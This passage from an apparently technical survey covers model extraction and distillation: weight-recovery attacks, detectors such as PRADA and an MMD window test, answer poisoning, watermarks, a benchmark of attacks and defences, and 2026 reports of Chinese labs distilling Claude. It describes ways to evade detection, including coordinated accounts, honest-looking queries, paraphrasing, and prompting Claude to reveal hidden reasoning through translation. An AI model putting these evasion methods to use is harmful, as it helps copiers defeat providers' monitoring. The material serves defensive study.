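Here p · q multiplies the corresponding entries and adds the results. Suppose p is (2, −1, 4) and q is (4, −2, 7). The first two entries have the same ratio, so a rule that required only two entries to agree would accept the pair. SimBreak computes s = 38 / 69 = 0.55 and D = 5.9%, far more than measurement error could explain. If q were (4, −2, 8), D would be zero. The biases must also agree at the same scale, which separates neurons whose boundaries are exactly parallel.

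With this change, the attack went from recovering none of the first-layer neurons to recovering all of them in all six networks. TraintoDefend was supposed to protect this layer. The recovered weights were accurate to about two parts in ten million, up to scale and sign. Wu and colleagues did not recover the signs or the later layers, so they have not shown a complete extraction.

The defence failed because it disrupted one attacker's software but left the information in the network's answers. Running the attack for 48 hours couldn't reveal this, because more data doesn't fix a faulty sorting rule. Making the neurons even more similar might not help, because a single neuron can easily replace several identical ones.

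Combining TraintoDefend with rounding might work better, because rounding forces the attacker to take wider steps, which more often switch several neurons at once. At a step of 0.001, this already happened in about 3% of attempts in the widest network. Wu and colleagues excluded altered outputs from their study, so the combination remains untested.

### Few tests against metamodels

Few tests of defences against metamodels seem to have been published, and most of them don't let the attacker adapt. Oh and colleagues' test of less detailed outputs is the main exception, because they trained kennen on the same kind of output that the victim returned. Huang and colleagues' retraining method hides one chosen property of the training data, not how the developer built the model. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether noise or TraintoDefend would hide an optimiser or the use of dropout.

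An attacker with a metamodel should be able to adapt to any defence easily by applying it to the reference models, without understanding why it works. The metamodel might even learn to recognise networks defended with TraintoDefend.

Padding a network, as *Net2Net* does, is a more promising way to hide its size, because the outputs don't change and retraining on padded reference models doesn't help the attacker. But the provider has to pay for the extra computation, and response times may still reveal it.

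### When disclosure may be better

Hiding a model's identity from competitors also hides it from customers. A provider could use a rewriting filter to conceal that it had replaced an expensive model with a cheap one. The disguised models that Zhang and colleagues tested similarly passed for better ones. Identification can also expose people who ignore a licence. Nasery and colleagues report that the makers of Llama3-V, released in 2024, withdrew it after outsiders used its answers to show that it was derived from another team's model.

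Keeping an attribute secret offers little protection when it is cheap to discover. OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues publish widths only for models it had since retired, but a competitor could have measured the other models' widths for less than a thousand dollars each before OpenAI changed its interface.

The case for disclosure is strongest for facts that determine what a customer is buying, such as the exact model, the precision of its weights and the type of GPU. A provider's statement could be false, so customers also need to be able to compare the model's answers with those of a trusted copy. This comparison is much harder if the provider rewrites the answers, even if it names the model.

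Training details are different, because a customer can judge a model's answers without knowing its optimiser or learning rate, while a competitor could use that information to avoid many training runs. The inference engine is a harder case, because an attacker who knows which engine is running also knows which security holes to try. Concealing the engine may gain the provider some time, but ten prompts can be enough to identify it, so installing the security updates is much better protection.

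## Defences against copying through queries

Hiding a model's optimiser, engine or weights doesn't stop anyone from copying its behaviour, because a copier needs only inputs and the model's answers. To prevent copying, a provider can look for suspicious queries, make queries more expensive, or alter the answers so that they work badly as training data. It can also mark the answers in the hope of recognising a copy later.

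### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector for the copying attacks of the time. Most of these attacks started from a few real images and generated many synthetic ones, often by changing every pixel of an existing image by a fixed amount. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image changes by 0.1, where 1 is the full range from black to white, the new image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, or slightly less if some pixels were already black or white. The distances between an attacker's images therefore cluster around a few values, while those between an honest customer's images roughly follow a bell curve.

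PRADA checks each client separately:

1. When a query arrives, PRADA records its distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it keeps only some of the earlier queries.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when numbers fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if W is below a threshold.

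On MNIST digits, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught two attacks within 30 queries of their switch from real to synthetic images, and raised no false alarms for the simulated honest clients. On traffic signs, with a threshold of 0.87, it missed one attack because the attack's large steps happened to produce natural-looking distances. With a threshold of 0.94, PRADA caught this attack after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that sent a series of photographs of each sign as it approached.

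An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take 3 to 10 times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses, so the detector at least makes copying harder.

Later attacks avoided even that overhead. *ES Attack* (2020) ran PRADA on 300,000 synthetic digit images from its own attack, and PRADA flagged none. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA is designed for queries that mix two very different kinds of images, so it is unsuitable for attacks that use only one kind. Attackers can also evade PRADA by splitting their queries among several clients, because it analyses each client's queries separately. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports that coordinated clients reduced PRADA's detection rate to zero.

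### Comparing whole windows of traffic

A provider can instead pool the queries of many accounts and ask whether the mixture has changed. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do this for text. Their detector compares the embeddings of a window of 1,500 incoming queries with those of past queries from honest customers. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

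MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two queries from the new window, y and y′ are two past queries, and k measures how similar two queries are, from 0 to 1. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between new queries, 0.5 between past queries, and 0.4 between a new query and a past one. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3.

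The detector sets its threshold by comparing many pairs of honest windows and taking the value that 95% of them stay below, so it needs no examples of attacks. It raised false alarms for 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window that contained only attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows when attack queries made up 10% of the window, and 59.0% when they made up 5%. Detecting diluted attacks requires large windows. In a test on five of the fourteen datasets, the detector caught only about 1% of attacks when it used windows of 100 queries and 5% of the queries were attacks.

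The task was probably easier than real monitoring. In many of the tests, the attack queries came from Wikipedia and the honest ones from sources such as film reviews or news, so the detector could tell them apart by subject. This would work less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose customers often change subject.

An attacker can also contaminate the past queries. When 5% of the supposedly honest queries came from the attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows. In another test, the attacker knew about the detector and chose queries that looked more like honest ones. At the 5% level, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The task was to sort film reviews into two classes, where guessing is about 50% accurate, so the surrogate lost about a third of its gain over guessing.

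### A limit on watching queries

How well any such detector can work depends on how different the attacker's queries are. If P is the distribution of honest queries and Q is the attacker's, then

Pr(alarm | attacker) − Pr(alarm | honest) ≤ m · TV(P, Q)

for m independent queries. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of queries. If it is 0.001, no detector that sees 50 queries can catch attackers more than 5 percentage points more often than it falsely accuses honest customers. With 1,500 queries the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out, which fits the finding that larger windows help. If the attacker's queries have exactly the honest distribution, the distance is zero and the detector can only guess, however much it sees.

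The bound applies only to detectors that use nothing but the content of the queries. A provider can also see payment details, network addresses and how fast an account sends requests. The bound doesn't establish whether honest-looking queries are good enough for copying, but they often are. For example, ordinary photographs were enough to copy the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### Making queries expensive

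Many services limit how many queries an account can send, but a copier can open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That would average about 667 exchanges per account, fewer than half the queries in one MMD window.

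Proof of work makes the client's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. A typical puzzle is to find a number that, when hashed with the query, gives a result starting with k zeros in binary. The client can only find such a number by trial and error, which takes about 2^k attempts, but the provider can check it in one step.

With k = 20, a computer that makes a million attempts per second needs about one second per query. Sixteen million queries would then take 185 days on one computer, but less than five hours on a thousand. This would barely slow a company that trains large language models, while every honest customer would wait an extra second per query. A calibrated version, which *FDINet* (2023) lists among earlier work on copying, adjusts the puzzle's difficulty. The provider must then decide who gets hard puzzles, and a copier whose queries look ordinary may get easy ones.

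### Answers that train badly

Prediction poisoning changes the probabilities a victim classifier returns, to mislead a surrogate trained on them. With cross-entropy loss, each of the surrogate's logits moves in proportion to the probability the victim returns for that class minus the surrogate's own. In a three-class problem, for example, a poisoned answer could reverse the direction for two of the classes.

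| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's current answer | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Victim's true answer | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Push from the true answer | +10 | +10 | −20 |
| Poisoned answer | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Push from the poisoned answer | 0 | −10 | +10 |

The provider can't see the surrogate, so it has to use a network of its own to estimate how its outputs would affect the surrogate's training. Larger changes to the returned probabilities disrupt that training more, but also make the probabilities less accurate for honest customers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and security.

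The poisoned answer still ranks "dog" first, so an attacker who keeps only the top class gets the same label as before. *D-ADD* concludes that defences which preserve the top class offer almost no protection against copying from hard labels. Altered answers can work well against attacks that use the probabilities. *Model-Guardian* (2025) reports that they reduced the accuracy of copies by 19% to 35% across six attacks that generate their own query images. In *ES Attack*, rounding the probabilities reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy only from 80.8% to 80.3%.

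An attacker may also be able to undo the changes. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) uses meta-learning to infer which defence a victim applies from how altered answers differ from unaltered ones. This is attribute inference, with the defence as the attribute. A generative model then tries to restore the original answers, and the attacker trains the surrogate on the results. The paper reports that this raised surrogate accuracy by up to 82.42% against four defences and showed promise against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++. *BESA* (2025) similarly restores altered outputs from encoders, which return a list of features instead of a class.

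### Text that teaches the wrong lesson

A language model usually returns text rather than probabilities, so a provider has to change the words. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) does this while the model writes. It uses a small proxy model as a stand-in for the surrogate and picks each token t with probability proportional to

exp( log p(t) / τ + λΔ(t) ), with Δ(t) = [ log q_{θ+εg}(t) − log q_θ(t) ] / ε

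p(t) is the victim's probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and q_θ(t) is the probability from the proxy with weights θ. The gradient g is the direction in which the proxy's error on a set of test questions rises fastest, so a proxy with weights θ + εg is slightly worse. Δ(t) is positive for tokens that are more probable under the worse proxy, and training on those tokens should make a surrogate worse too. λ sets how strongly ADS raises their probability.

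Suppose the model would write "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "thus". The weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e^0.7 ≈ 0.81, so the model now writes "thus" 57% of the time. A reader would hardly notice, but the effect on a surrogate is supposed to add up over many tokens. That effect depends on the surrogate reacting to training much as the proxy does.

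DOGe instead retrains the victim model's final layer so that the model's text is less useful for training a copy. Trace rewriting has a language model rewrite each finished answer before the customer sees it.

### Marks that a copy might inherit

A provider that can't prevent copying may want to prove it happened. One way is to put a watermark in the text and look for it in a suspect model. In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" quarter of the vocabulary, which changes at every step. The model adds 2 to the logit of every green token. This multiplies their combined odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which would raise a combined probability of 25% to 71%. When one token is almost certain, the change makes little difference, which limits the harm to the text.

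A surrogate trained on this text may learn a slight preference for the same tokens. To test a suspect, the provider counts the green tokens g among T tokens of its output and computes

z = (g − 0.25T) / √(0.1875T)

With 300 green tokens out of 1,000, z is 50 / 13.7 = 3.65. Chance would produce a value this high about once in 8,000 tests, provided that a model that isn't a copy picks green tokens a quarter of the time and the tokens are independent.

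A lineage test does not need a watermark. DuFFin, for example, gives the suspect and victim models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers agree. Two good models also agree when both are right, so the provider has to compare the suspect with models of similar ability that were not copied from the victim.

### Six attacks, ten defences

Until recently, researchers tested most of these defences with different models and attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six copying attacks and ten defences under the same conditions. Two of these researchers had also designed the MMD detector.

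The attacks had a budget of 1,000 queries. Four of them drew their queries from a shared pool of real users' requests to chatbots (80%) and questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge (20%). The comparison of attacks used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters as the victim and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion as the surrogate.

Accuracy in the table is the average over six standard tests. Fidelity measures how similar the surrogate's answers are to the victim's on 3,000 new prompts, where 1 means identical and 0 means about as similar as two unrelated texts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

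| Attack | What it trains on | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The victim's answers | 61.1 | 0.34 | 12 |
| SODA | The same, then preferring the victim's answers to the surrogate's own | 61.1 | 0.34 | 12 |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, cut out of the victim's text | 61.1 | 0.07 | 6 |
| QEDKS | Answers to template and follow-up questions | 59.1 | 0.35 | 12 |
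| LoRD | The victim's answers and the surrogate's own attempts | 57.4 | 0.29 | 19 |
| GAD | Feedback from a network that tells the two models apart | 55.8 | 0.15 | 56 |

No attack was best on every measure, and the more elaborate ones did not beat simple training on the victim's answers. Much of the accuracy probably did not come from copying, since the surrogate was already a capable chat model and SeqKD reached 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. The results do not include the surrogate's accuracy before the attack, so it is hard to tell how much the surrogate learned. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's fidelity fell to 0.14 and its repetition rose to 46%. This may reflect the training settings, which stayed the same for every budget, more than the value of additional answers.

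Most of the defence tests used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the victim and the 7-billion-parameter version without chat training as the surrogate. The next table shows how the three methods for spoiling text affected three of the attacks. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 / −0.02 | 56.8 / −0.04 | 56.6 / −0.04 | 57.3 / −0.02 |
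| QEDKS | 63.3 / 0.14 | 59.8 / −0.07 | 63.8 / 0.18 | 62.6 / 0.09 |
| SODA | 57.7 / 0.04 | 58.3 / 0.04 | 57.5 / 0.04 | 57.1 / 0.04 |

ADS clearly hurt QEDKS but slightly raised SODA's accuracy. DOGe slightly helped QEDKS, and trace rewriting lowered accuracy in every case, but by at most 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of these defences depends on the attack, because each attack uses the answers differently.

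A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that SeqKD trained its surrogate much less than QEDKS did. SeqKD updated the surrogate about 31 times, while QEDKS updated it about 125 times with steps ten times as large. Even without a defence, the SeqKD surrogate's outputs resembled the victim's no more than unrelated text would, so the defences had hardly any copying to prevent. A fair test of these defences would need a SeqKD attack that succeeds when there is no defence.

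The same problem affects the tests for tracing copies. Three watermarking methods, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, mostly failed to leave a detectable trace. Training that barely changes the surrogate can't pass on a watermark, so SeqKD's results are weak evidence about these methods. QEDKS trained its surrogate harder, but the ADFP test still gave no convincing evidence of copying (a p-value of about 0.88). GINSEW hides a periodic signal in the choice of words. Its score for QEDKS was about 24 times as high with the watermark as without it, but both scores were below 0.0000000000000000001, which is effectively zero.

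Radioactivity, which uses green tokens, gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for QEDKS whether or not the surrogate had trained on watermarked text. This result is more worrying because a provider that relied on the test would have falsely accused a model with near certainty. The surrogate's text must have violated the test's assumptions, perhaps because the detector counted repeated phrases each time they appeared.

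DuFFin did worse than guessing. The three surrogates gave the victim's answer to 25%, 25% and 47% of 508 questions, while four models that hadn't learned from its answers agreed with it on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%. The surrogate agreed with the victim more often than the other model in only 2 of the 12 possible pairs. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the model that agreed on 71% was the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, which comes from the same developer as the victim and probably shares much of its training data. In practice, though, a provider would have to rule out such innocent reasons for agreement.

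The query detectors could recognise one of the two attacks tested. The table shows the share of 50-query batches flagged. SEAT is an earlier detector that looks for pairs of very similar queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches | QEDKS batches | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

QEDKS generates nearly all its questions from templates and earlier answers, so they look different from ordinary traffic. SeqKD's queries were mostly real users' requests, and the detectors missed almost all of them, as expected from the theoretical limit. The false-alarm rates are very rough because there were only four honest batches, and PRADA's 25% means it wrongly flagged one of them.

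Finally, the benchmark tested a copier who rewrites watermarked answers before training on them, using the Llama models and SeqKD. Paraphrasing the answers lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and cut its fidelity by more than half. Translating them into French and back lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points and fidelity by at least three quarters. A competitor who mainly wants accuracy could therefore paraphrase with little loss, but one who wants a faithful copy could not. It is still unclear whether paraphrasing removes watermarks, because none of the three had left a convincing trace in the surrogate even when the answers were not rewritten.

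### What providers report

In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the companies behind the 16 million exchanges. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly by publication.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In the article, Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations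 were meant to hold back China's progress.

The figures grew in September. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article on Anthropic's latest misuse report, gives a total of almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, made from May to July, to Alibaba. Some queries were meant to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training, in one case by asking Claude to act as a translator and put its "working memory" into Japanese. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

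The US government has taken the companies' side. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation in which they accused six Chinese companies and said that the Chinese government probably knew. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use.

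These remain accusations. A provider can see which accounts sent queries and may be able to link them to a company, but it can't see what the company trained on the answers, and the benchmark suggests that lineage tests can't yet show this either. The advisory also contains at least one error. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures also don't measure how common the practice is in China's AI industry.

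Providers describe their countermeasures only in general terms. A Russian summary of *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists classifiers that look for suspicious traffic, behavioural fingerprints, stricter account checks, information shared with other labs, and changes to the product, the interface and the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company disrupted the campaigns it found and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Neither source gives detection or false-alarm rates.

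The agencies recommend similar monitoring, including checks for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. These checks don't depend on what the queries look like, so the limit on monitoring queries doesn't apply to them. The agencies also want providers to share what they find, because the accused companies allegedly spread their queries over several providers and resellers and switch automatically when one route closes.

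They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This spares most honest customers, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. The advisory itself says that the accused companies check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. The benchmark also offers little evidence that the available methods would make a copy much worse.

Copiers may not need to query the victim model themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that they can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct querying. If genuine customers produced those conversations, the provider has no suspicious queries to detect and could spoil or watermark the answers only by doing so for every customer.
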